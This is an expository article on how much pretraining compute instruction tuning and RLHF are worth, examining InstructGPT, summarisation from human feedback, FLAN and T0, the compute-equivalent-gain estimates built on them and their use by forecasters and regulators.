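# How much training compute instruction tuning and RLHF are worth in language models

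## Base models, tuned models and the measurement of gains in compute

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model. In the second stage, they train the base model further on a much smaller amount of material that people have written or judged. Instruction tuning uses examples of instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce the kind of response people prefer. A model that has gone through either or both is called a tuned model, and nearly every chatbot runs on one.

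Tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining, but its benefit can be expressed as the amount of extra pretraining a base model would have needed to do as well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this factor the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. A CEG of 5 on a test means that the tuned model performs as well on it as a base model with five times the training compute. For InstructGPT, the tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, the paper estimates a CEG above 3,900 on human ratings of instruction following and no gain on many standard language benchmarks. One can read such figures as evidence that tuning replaces a great deal of scale, or hold that tuning only brings out what the model learned in pretraining, or that no single multiple describes its effect.

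### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model responds to an instruction by continuing the text. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well write more phrases of the same sort. This is a reasonable prediction, because the request looks like a line from a worksheet or a list of essay topics, where the next line is usually another request. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing the task a user wants.

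*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, shows outputs from the base and tuned models side by side. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) produced three more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list does in a short program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. The researchers picked these prompts to make a point, but they note that GPT-3 gives an answer to the program question about half the time. The four options were a reasonable continuation of an exam paper, so a grader who saw only that output could not have told whether GPT-3 could explain the program.

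A base model's score on a test depends on both what the model can do and how well the prompt brings out that ability (elicitation). A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A few-shot prompt also contains several solved examples, so the most likely continuation is an answer in the same format.

The choice of prompt can greatly affect a model's score. In the published GPT-3 results, Davidson and colleagues found that on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with solved examples in the prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter model without any. That is a gain of more than 26 times in compute from changing the prompt alone. On two other benchmarks, PhysicalQA and CoQA, the gain was about twofold. A compute-equivalent gain for tuning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers prompted the base model. Ouyang and colleagues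 tested GPT-3 both on its own and with a few-shot prefix meant to put it into an "instruction-following mode". To find a good prefix, two of them held a contest, each spending an hour with the model.

### The three steps of tuning

InstructGPT's three-step recipe, adapted from earlier work on training models to summarise text, has become the standard pattern for RLHF. Developers of purely instruction-tuned models stop after the first step.

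The first step is supervised training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write good responses to prompts. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. The labelers made up most of them, and the rest came from customers of OpenAI's API, the paid service through which outside programmers used GPT-3. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, but the text is now an instruction followed by a good response. Ouyang and colleagues went through the data 16 times. The model was already overfitting after the first pass (its predictions on unseen examples had stopped improving), but further passes still raised the ratings people gave its responses.

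The second step produces a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Labelers see between four and nine responses to the same prompt and rank them. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Training then minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta)=\underset{\text{pairs}}{\text{mean}}\;\bigl[-\ln\sigma(s_w-s_l)\bigr],\qquad s_w=r_\theta(x,y_w),\quad s_l=r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

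Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other response, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores the reward model $r_\theta$ gives them. The loss is averaged over the pairs from each prompt and then over all prompts, so a prompt with nine responses counts the same as one with four. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first response. If both responses score the same, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The finished model predicted the choices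 of the labelers who had trained it 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers it had never seen 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model had little room to improve.

In the third step the model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The full objective, which training maximises, is:

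$$\text{objective}(\phi)=E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log\pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\phi^{RL}$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the model after the supervised step. Each $E$ is an average, the first over the model's own responses and the second over pretraining text. The term with $\beta$ penalises the model for moving away from $\pi^{SFT}$. If training raises a response's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the natural logarithm of that tenfold increase is 2.3, so its reward must be 2.3$\beta$ higher to offset the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a model optimised against it without restraint will produce responses that score well but that people dislike. The last term, with $\gamma$,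 mixes ordinary pretraining text back in. OpenAI added it because without it the tuned models got worse on some reading-comprehension and translation tests, a loss it called an "alignment tax".

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, unlike a chip's speed, which is a rate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed.

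For most language models one can estimate the total without knowing anything about the hardware:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many. Two plus four makes six. The estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in its context, which is small in large models unless the context is very long, and it applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. There is also some variation in what people count as $N$. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers,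 while the later "Chinchilla" study of scaling included them, a discrepancy that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines.

GPT-3's reported pretraining compute agrees closely with the rule. The model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days. At 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations per petaflop/s-day, that is 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

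The supervised step for the largest model took 4.9 units of compute and the reinforcement learning took 60, together under 2% of the 3,640 units used for pretraining. Davidson and colleagues estimate only 0.31% by counting tokens in the tuning data, but they leave out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed back in. By either estimate, tuning took very little compute, though neither figure includes the labelers' wages. Pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to writers from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI. Reasoning training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at working through problems, may have lowered that share since then.

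### The compute-equivalent gain and two ways to estimate it

Take a base model trained with compute $C$, tune it, and measure the score of the tuned version. Let $C'$ be the compute with which a base model would reach that same score without tuning. Then

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues add two conditions. The models should belong to one family, with the same architecture and data, and each should split its compute between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the best result. Published comparisons rarely meet the second condition. Davidson and colleagues also leave the compute used for tuning out of $C$ and report it separately. When tuning adds 1 or 2%, including it would hardly change the ratio.

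The score can come from a benchmark, usually as the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. It can also be a preference win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters choose one model's response over another's. To put many models on one scale, Ouyang and colleagues compared each with the same opponent, the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised training. They chose it because its quality was near the middle of the group. A model with a 50% win rate is level with that opponent. A win rate records how often raters preferred a response, but not how much better they thought it was.

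$C'$ is hard to determine because a base model that exactly matches the tuned one almost never exists. A hypothetical family of models, all trained on 500 billion tokens, illustrates the two ways to deal with this.

| Invented model | Pretraining compute (operations) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 billion parameters | 3 × 10²¹ | 30% |
| Base, 10 billion parameters | 3 × 10²² | 42% |
| Base, 100 billion parameters | 3 × 10²³ | 54% |
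| Tuned, 1 billion parameters | 3 × 10²¹ | 48% |

One way to estimate the CEG is to find a larger base model that the tuned model beats. Here the tuned model with 1 billion parameters scores above the base model with 10 billion. A base model would therefore need more than 3 × 10²² operations to match it, so the lower bound on the CEG is 3 × 10²² divided by 3 × 10²¹, or 10. The base model with 100 billion parameters scores higher than the tuned model, so if scores rise steadily with compute, the CEG is also below 100. Most of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues use this method because it needs only two published scores. Where a benchmark offered several such pairs, they generally kept the one with the highest ratio. The method cannot give an upper bound if the tuned model beats the largest base model. Had the tuned model scored 60%, the table would show that the CEG was above 100, but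 not whether it was 110 or 10,000.

The other way is to fit a curve $P=f(C)$ to the base models' scores and read it backwards, which gives

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{f^{-1}(P_{tuned})}{C}$$

In the table, each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, so $f(C)=30+12\log_{10}(C/(3\times10^{21}))$. The tuned model scores 18 points higher than its base model, which equals the gain from 1.5 tenfold increases. A base model would therefore need $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, times the compute to match it, roughly 9.5 × 10²² operations instead of 3 × 10²¹. The CEG is about 32, which is within the range given by the first method.

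A fitted curve gives a definite CEG, while a pair of models gives only a bound, but the curve's estimate is very sensitive to its slope, which appears in an exponent. If the base models had gained only 4 points per tenfold step, the same 18-point improvement would have given a CEG of $10^{4.5}$, or about 32,000, even though the tuned model was no better. Extrapolating beyond the largest base model makes this problem worse. One example is Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model with further training on scientific papers. On MATH, a hard mathematics benchmark, the Minerva model with 8 billion parameters beat the PaLM model with 540 billion, which gives a CEG above 67. A fitted curve gave a CEG of 1,700 for the same improvement, and 1.2 million when Minerva could also take a majority vote over many attempts. Davidson and colleagues, who made these estimates, judged some of the curve-based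 ones implausibly high.

Many published multiples are really ratios of parameters, and whether one may read them as compute depends on the tokens. From $C\approx 6ND$, the ratio of two models' compute is

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}=\frac{N_2D_2}{N_1D_1}$$

which reduces to $N_2/N_1$ only if $D_1=D_2$. For GPT-3 it does, since OpenAI trained every size on 300 billion tokens. When its labelers preferred a tuned model of 1.3 billion parameters to the base model of 175 billion, the ratio of about 135 held for compute as well. Elsewhere the shortcut can fail badly. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on how to estimate training compute, works through two language models that it leaves unnamed. The first has 3.8 billion parameters and saw 3.3 trillion tokens, which makes about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The second has only 600 million parameters but saw 36 trillion tokens, which makes 1.3 × 10²³.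 The model with a sixth of the parameters took 1.7 times the compute. Developers do not always publish token counts, either. For one of their estimates Davidson and colleagues had to assume that two models from Anthropic had seen the same amount of text.

The definition so far is based on how much more compute a base model would need to match a tuned model of a fixed size. One could instead start from a base model and calculate how much less compute a tuned model would need to match it. The two results agree if the gain is the same at every scale, but that is a strong assumption, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a function of compute.

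### Who uses the number

Forecasters of AI progress already track how fast developers add compute and data, and a CEG lets them put improvements from tuning on the same scale. The matter is more pressing for regulators, some of whom use training compute to decide which models to scrutinize. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to be as capable as the most advanced models, and gives its provider extra duties. Someone who tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the tuning uses more than a third of the original compute. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce the provider rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act counts the operations spent on tuning, whereas Heim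 and Koessler would count only pretraining, because tuning adds so few operations and scaling laws describe performance as a function of pretraining. Neither method measures how much the tuning improved the model. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and tuned with a CEG of 5 performs, by that measure, like a base model well above the threshold, while its official total barely changes. Developers who test a model for dangerous abilities also cannot know what later tuning will add, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. The size of the buffer depends on the expected gain. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included a margin of this kind by counting a test task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten.

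## The claim that human feedback is worth a hundredfold increase in model size

The largest estimates of what tuning is worth come from asking people to choose between responses. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF makes models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase". They concluded that aligning existing models was, for the time being, a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike and two colleagues, reported that people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger, and that the tuning used less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. That is about 500 hours for each of the roughly 40 labelers.

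### The precedent in summarisation

OpenAI had already found a smaller gain of the same kind on a single task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, so the site offers millions of examples. The researchers kept 123,169 posts and first trained models to imitate the users' summaries. Labelers then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those choices and trained the summarisation models against it with PPO.

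To score a model, labelers compared its summaries with the ones users had written of their own posts. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the users' summaries.

The larger model in this comparison had already gone through supervised training to write summaries, so the tenfold gain is what feedback added to that training. This makes the comparison a stricter test than one with plain GPT-3, which may lose simply because it continues the prompt instead of answering it. The gain also carried over to other material. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained only on Reddit posts, summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

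Some of the advantage may have come from the data rather than the method. The supervised models imitated summaries written by Reddit users, while the feedback models drew on thousands of hours of work by labelers the researchers had trained and monitored. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford the obvious control, a supervised model trained on an equal amount of carefully written summaries. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of their lead at 6.7 billion parameters.

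### InstructGPT's results

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Besides the 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for which labelers ranked several responses, and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. Each ranking covered at least four responses, which make six pairs, so the reward model learned from roughly 200,000 comparisons or more. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

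Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Labelers found that 46% asked for a piece of writing and 11% asked for ideas, such as ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, the tasks most common in academic benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

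On these prompts, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prefix to help it follow instructions. This ranking is based on each model's win rate against the common opponent, but the researchers also compared the 175-billion-parameter models directly. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time (±4 points).

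The drop from 85% to 71% means that the prefix alone made up about half of GPT-3's deficit, measured in reward-model points. Under the formula that turns a difference in reward-model scores into a probability, an 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points and a 71% win rate to a lead of 0.9. The researchers had to tune the model to make up the rest.

One objection is that the people who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might only have learned the tastes of 40 contractors. To test this, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This rules out narrow overfitting to the original labelers, but both groups came from the same hiring firms, so the result is weaker evidence of how the public would have chosen.

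The choice of prompts is a more serious concern, because they came from people who were already using an early InstructGPT and wrote in a style that suited it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these were unfinished texts for the model to continue, such as the opening of a story. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. If GPT-3 had lost only because it treats instructions as text to be continued, it should have largely caught up on these prompts.

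OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API after more than a year of trials, and reported later in 2022 that customers also preferred them on average. Some customers, however, found their responses much less creative than the base models', a problem OpenAI had not noticed when it ran public benchmarks.

### Why two estimates of the cost differ fivefold

This improvement took little compute by either estimate. OpenAI's figures put the supervised step at 0.13% of GPT-3's pretraining compute and the reinforcement learning at 1.65%, while Davidson and colleagues estimate 0.31% for both together.

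The estimate compares the number of tokens in fine-tuning with the 300 billion in pretraining. Supervised training went through about 13,000 demonstrations 16 times. If each were 2,048 tokens long, the most GPT-3 can process at once, that would be 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of the pretraining total. The reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes, each a response to one prompt. At the same length, that would be 524 million tokens, or 0.17%.

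The figure for the supervised step agrees with OpenAI's, so the whole discrepancy lies in the reinforcement learning, where 0.17% is about a tenth of the reported cost. The difference is the pretraining text that Davidson and colleagues left out. OpenAI mixed in eight examples of it for every episode, or about 2 million. If each was 2,048 tokens long, they add

$$8\times256{,}000\times2{,}048\approx4.2\text{ billion tokens}$$

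which is 1.4% of pretraining. The reinforcement learning then comes to 1.57%, close to the reported 1.65%. Neither paper makes this calculation, but it accounts for nearly all of the gap. Generating the responses and scoring them could explain the rest.

The higher figure is therefore correct for InstructGPT as OpenAI released it. The lower one may be more accurate for the preference result alone, because mixing in pretraining text made little difference to the labelers' ratings. Roughly four fifths of the compute was used to preserve abilities that the preference test did not measure.

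### How a factor of 135 became "more than 3,900"

The larger model is about 135 times the size of the smaller one and took 132 times as much compute to train, according to the exact figures in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless put the compute-equivalent gain on instruction following at more than 3,900.

They started from the chart in which Ouyang and colleagues plot each model's win rate against its size, and read off the gain from each stage of improvement separately:

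- A good prompt improved GPT-3 by more than a 130-fold increase in size did.
- Supervised training improved on the prompted model by more than a 30-fold increase did.
- RLHF improved on the supervised model by more than a 130-fold increase did.

They multiplied the last two, the gains that come from tuning, and 30 × 130 is 3,900.

The factors are the ratios between the sizes OpenAI had available: 175 divided by 6 is about 30, and 175 divided by 1.3 is about 130. So the first factor says, in effect, that a supervised model with 6 billion parameters did better than prompted GPT-3 with 175 billion. The second says that an RLHF model with 1.3 billion did at least as well as a supervised model with 175 billion. To join them, one has to assume that the supervised model with 175 billion parameters would in turn match a base model 30 times its own size. That base model would have

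$$1.3\text{ billion}\times3{,}900\approx5.1\text{ trillion parameters}$$

and OpenAI had nothing of the kind to compare. Trained on 300 billion tokens like the rest of the family, it would have needed about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly half of what Davidson and colleagues take as the common estimate for GPT-4. The 30-fold gain was measured between 6 and 175 billion parameters, and the calculation applies it between 175 billion and 5 trillion.

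Multiplying gains in this way soon leads to absurd results. The 3,900 is a gain over GPT-3 with a good prompt, and the prompt itself accounts for a gain of more than 130. If the factors multiply, the tuned model's gain over plain GPT-3 is 130 × 30 × 130, or about 507,000, and a base model would need some 660 trillion parameters to match it. Davidson and colleagues do not carry the multiplication this far. They suspect that combining several improvements yields much less than the product of the separate gains, because the products grow so fast.

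The two stages are also less separate than the calculation implies. The supervised models on the chart went through the demonstrations 16 times, but OpenAI started the reinforcement learning from different models, which had gone through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. RLHF also used more human judgements than supervised training did, so the second factor includes the value of the extra data.

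A footnote to the estimate gives a different product, 4 × 130 = 520, which looks like it was left over from an earlier draft. The 4 may be the ratio between the two smaller models (6 divided by 1.3 is 4.6). If so, the drafters first compared neighbouring sizes and later found a pair further apart. Even a factor of 520 would imply a base model with 676 billion parameters, almost four times as many as the largest that OpenAI tested.

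Davidson and colleagues also call the preference measure "overly optimistic", because the reinforcement learning optimised for what the test measured. The criticism has some merit, but the match was not exact. Labelers prioritised helpfulness during training, whereas OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

None of this shows that the true figure is below 3,900. The direct comparison gives a lower bound of about 132, which is no higher only because there was no larger GPT-3 to test. The small InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a good prompt, so it won with some margin. But Davidson and colleagues point out that a very high multiple can mean either that tuning helps a great deal or that extra pretraining hardly helps. A larger base model knows more and writes better, but its pretraining still doesn't particularly steer it towards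 fulfilling requests. When scale raises the score so little, it takes an enormous increase in scale to match even a modest improvement from tuning.

### Counting the reward model

The ratio of 135 counts only the model that answers the user. To train that model, OpenAI also needed a reward model and a value model, which estimates partway through a response what reward it will earn. Both had 6 billion parameters, whatever the size of the model being trained. Reward models with 175 billion parameters had proved unstable in training and would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Keeping one size also made the three InstructGPT models easier to compare. The two extra models were a minor addition to the largest InstructGPT model, but each was more than four times as big as the smallest.

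The reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the value model started from the finished reward model, so the pair required one additional pretraining run. Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues include that run in the comparison. The correction below is therefore not a published estimate, but the arithmetic is short:

$$\frac{175}{1.3+6}\approx24$$

The ratio is slightly lower in training compute. The GPT-3 version closest to 6 billion parameters has 6.7 billion, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists its training compute as 1.20 × 10²² operations, five times that of the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

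| Tuned model | Pretraining counted | Operations | Compute of the largest GPT-3, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | Its own | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 132 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | Its own and the reward model's | 1.44 × 10²² | 22 |
| InstructGPT, 6 billion | Its own, which can also serve for the reward model | 1.20 × 10²² | 26 |

The last row needs no correction, because a developer can build the tuned model and both helper models from a single pretrained model of that size. Labelers also preferred the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. All three multiples are lower bounds.

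The factor of 132 overstates how much pretraining the tuning replaced, because the small model learned from the scores of a reward model with five times its own pretraining compute. OpenAI already had the 6-billion-parameter model, and it used one reward model for all three sizes and could have used it for more. Once trained, the small model runs without the reward model and uses less than a hundredth of the large model's compute per token. These are good reasons to build small tuned models, but they don't change how much pretraining the result depended on.

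It is hard to tell how much the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, gained from its 6-billion-parameter reward model, because Ouyang and colleagues used no other size. In the summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the reward model's size raised its accuracy in predicting labelers' choices by about 1.8 percentage points, so going from 1.3 to 6 billion parameters should add about 4 points. On news articles, which the reward models had not seen in training, the 1.3-billion-parameter version agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 66.5%. With a reward model of its own size, the smallest InstructGPT would probably have done somewhat worse, but perhaps still well enough to beat GPT-3. The tenfold gain in the summarisation study needs no such adjustment, because all three networks were the same size and the reward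 model started from the supervised model.

The largest GPT-3 was also a weaker model than its training compute allowed. It was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, whereas the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 230. DeepMind later trained Chinchilla on about 19 tokens per parameter to test a better balance between size and data. A base model with GPT-3's compute and Chinchilla's balance would have been smaller and better at predicting text. Labelers might have liked its responses more, in which case 132 and the corrected figures are all somewhat too high as measures of compute.

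### What forecasters did with the figure

Forecasters have quoted the 3,900 figure without adopting it as their own estimate. In March 2024 Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how quickly such improvements add up, as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI. They list the gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following, along with a gain of more than 130 on a few benchmarks and none on many others. For the forecast they needed a single value for an "average task", and they chose 30. They reasoned that OpenAI had optimised InstructGPT for chat, and that the model gained a lot on summarisation and truthfulness but little on commonsense reasoning. The 30 is a judgement, and they describe their way of averaging as makeshift and weighted towards the lower values.

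They did not multiply gains at full strength either. When they combine two kinds of improvement, they raise the smaller gain to a power below 1, usually 0.6. Applied to the two factors behind the 3,900, that rule gives

$$130\times30^{0.6}\approx1{,}000$$

With an exponent of 0.1, which Lifland and colleagues use for some methods that largely overlap, the result is only about 180. They present these exponents as guesses, and one of the few cases they could check contradicted them. Two techniques for getting a model to reason and act in steps had separate gains of about 4 and 400 on a question-answering benchmark, and a combined gain of about 1,800, slightly more than the product of the two. Those figures come from a line through two data points, so they are weak evidence that gains multiply, but they show that a discount is not always justified.

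Davidson and colleagues gave the 3,900 figure little prominence. It does not appear in their web summary, where the typical gain from the techniques they surveyed is between 5 and 30 times.

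## The claim that instruction tuning beats larger models on unseen tasks

Benchmark results, like human preferences, suggest that tuning can substitute for scale. In 2021 a team at Google and an open research project called BigScience each compared an instruction-tuned model with GPT-3 on benchmarks that score correct answers rather than style. Neither group used RLHF. Both reported that their model outscored the larger GPT-3 on types of task their model had not been trained on. Tuning did raise the scores, but the model-size ratios that people quote from this work also reflect differences between the base models.

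### How the researchers kept test tasks out of the tuning data

A model tuned on film reviews may do well on other film reviews without learning to follow instructions in general. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, guarded against this by sorting 62 public datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn an example into an instruction. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

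"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" counts a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data contained nothing from any cluster the dataset belongs to. To test on inference, the researchers tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, on the other clusters. To test on translation, they went back to LaMDA-PT and tuned it again without the translation data. FLAN is therefore a set of models tuned separately from the same base model. Where two clusters were close, the researchers removed both, so the models tested on inference had seen no paraphrase data either.

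BigScience tuned a single model, T0, and held out four types of task at once: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* how 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote the prompts and were encouraged to vary them. In one prompt, the user poses as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

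The two groups disagreed about whether to train on paraphrase data when testing on inference. BigScience kept it in, on the grounds that two sentences must imply each other to be paraphrases, while inference tests only whether one implies the other. One of the researchers checked two of the inference datasets and found almost no examples that were also paraphrases. BigScience also concedes that some of its question-answering data may contain questions that amount to inference or pronoun tasks. T0's test is therefore a little less strict than FLAN's.

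An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that much of the benefit of instruction tuning came from the instructions themselves. When they tuned the model on only the inputs and outputs from the same datasets, then gave it instructions at test time, it averaged 37.3 over four held-out task clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. Labelling each example with the name of its task and dataset, in tuning and at test time, raised the average to 47.0. Performance on unseen tasks also rose as they added clusters to the tuning data, and had not levelled off at seven, the most they tried.

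### Scores against GPT-3

FLAN outscored GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had solved examples in its prompt, and on 10 datasets when only GPT-3 had them. Both counts use the template that did best on a separate development set. T0, with only 11 billion parameters, matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. Its scores are medians over all the prompts for a dataset, so the researchers could not raise them by picking the best prompt.

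GPT-3's scores came from OpenAI's paper, which gives one prompt per dataset. To see how much the prompt mattered, Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's API on RTE, an inference dataset with two possible answers, using the same ten prompts as for T0. OpenAI had reported 63.5%. Its prompt now gave 58.8%, and the median of the other nine was 53%, barely better than chance. T0's median was 81%. GPT-3's published scores probably reflect well-chosen prompts, so in this respect the comparison favored GPT-3.

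T0 fell short on HellaSwag and Winogrande, where the task is to finish a passage or fill a gap in a sentence. Similarly, FLAN improved on its base model in only three of seven commonsense and pronoun datasets. Wei and colleagues think an instruction is largely redundant when the task already looks like ordinary text to be continued. When BigScience dropped the instructions from HellaSwag, T0's score rose from 34% to 58%, but the same change made little difference on Winogrande.

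### From parameters to compute

BigScience describes T0 as outperforming models up to 16 times its size, which is 175 billion parameters divided by 11 billion. The ratio in training compute is smaller, and the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token does not apply to T0's base model. That model is T5, which Google built in two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Each token passes through only one half, so training takes about three operations per parameter per token. On this basis *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* puts the 11-billion-parameter T5, which trained on a trillion tokens, at 3.30 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³. The ratio is

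$$\frac{175}{11}\times\frac{300\text{ billion tokens}}{1{,}000\text{ billion tokens}}\times\frac{6}{3}\approx9.5$$

T5 was trained on more than three times as much text as GPT-3, which cuts the ratio from 16 to about 5. T5 also needs less compute per token for its size, which doubles the ratio to about 10.

Two smaller additions to T0's compute lower the ratio further. T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, which is not well suited to answering prompts, so BigScience started from a version trained on another 100 billion tokens with ordinary next-token prediction. This adds about 10% to the compute. The instruction tuning took 27 hours on half as many processors as T5's pretraining, which ran for 528 hours, so it used about 2.6% as much compute as that original run. With both included, GPT-3 used about 8.5 times as much compute as T0.

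FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, has fewer parameters than GPT-3 but used more training compute because it trained on more text. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on the dialogue model built from LaMDA-PT, reports that training took 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU chips running at 56.5% of their peak speed. That comes to 3.55 × 10²³ operations, 13% more than GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists a higher figure of 5.54 × 10²³, which is 76% more than GPT-3 and matches what the usual rule gives for 674 billion tokens.

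The lower figure is more plausible. At full speed those chips could have performed about 6.3 × 10²³ operations in 57.7 days, so the higher figure would require them to run at 88% of peak. The 2.49 trillion tokens of pretraining data that Wei and colleagues report must be the size of the collection, not the amount used for training, because one full pass would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times what the chips could perform in that time.

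By either figure, FLAN's base model was trained with more compute than the model FLAN beat. FLAN's win therefore implies a compute-equivalent gain of at least 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the figure. Because both lower bounds are below 1, the win is not evidence that tuning replaced any pretraining, however many datasets FLAN won on.

Tuning LaMDA-PT into FLAN nevertheless took very little compute. It ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or 246 million tokens in total. For a model of this size, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.06% of the lower estimate of pretraining compute.

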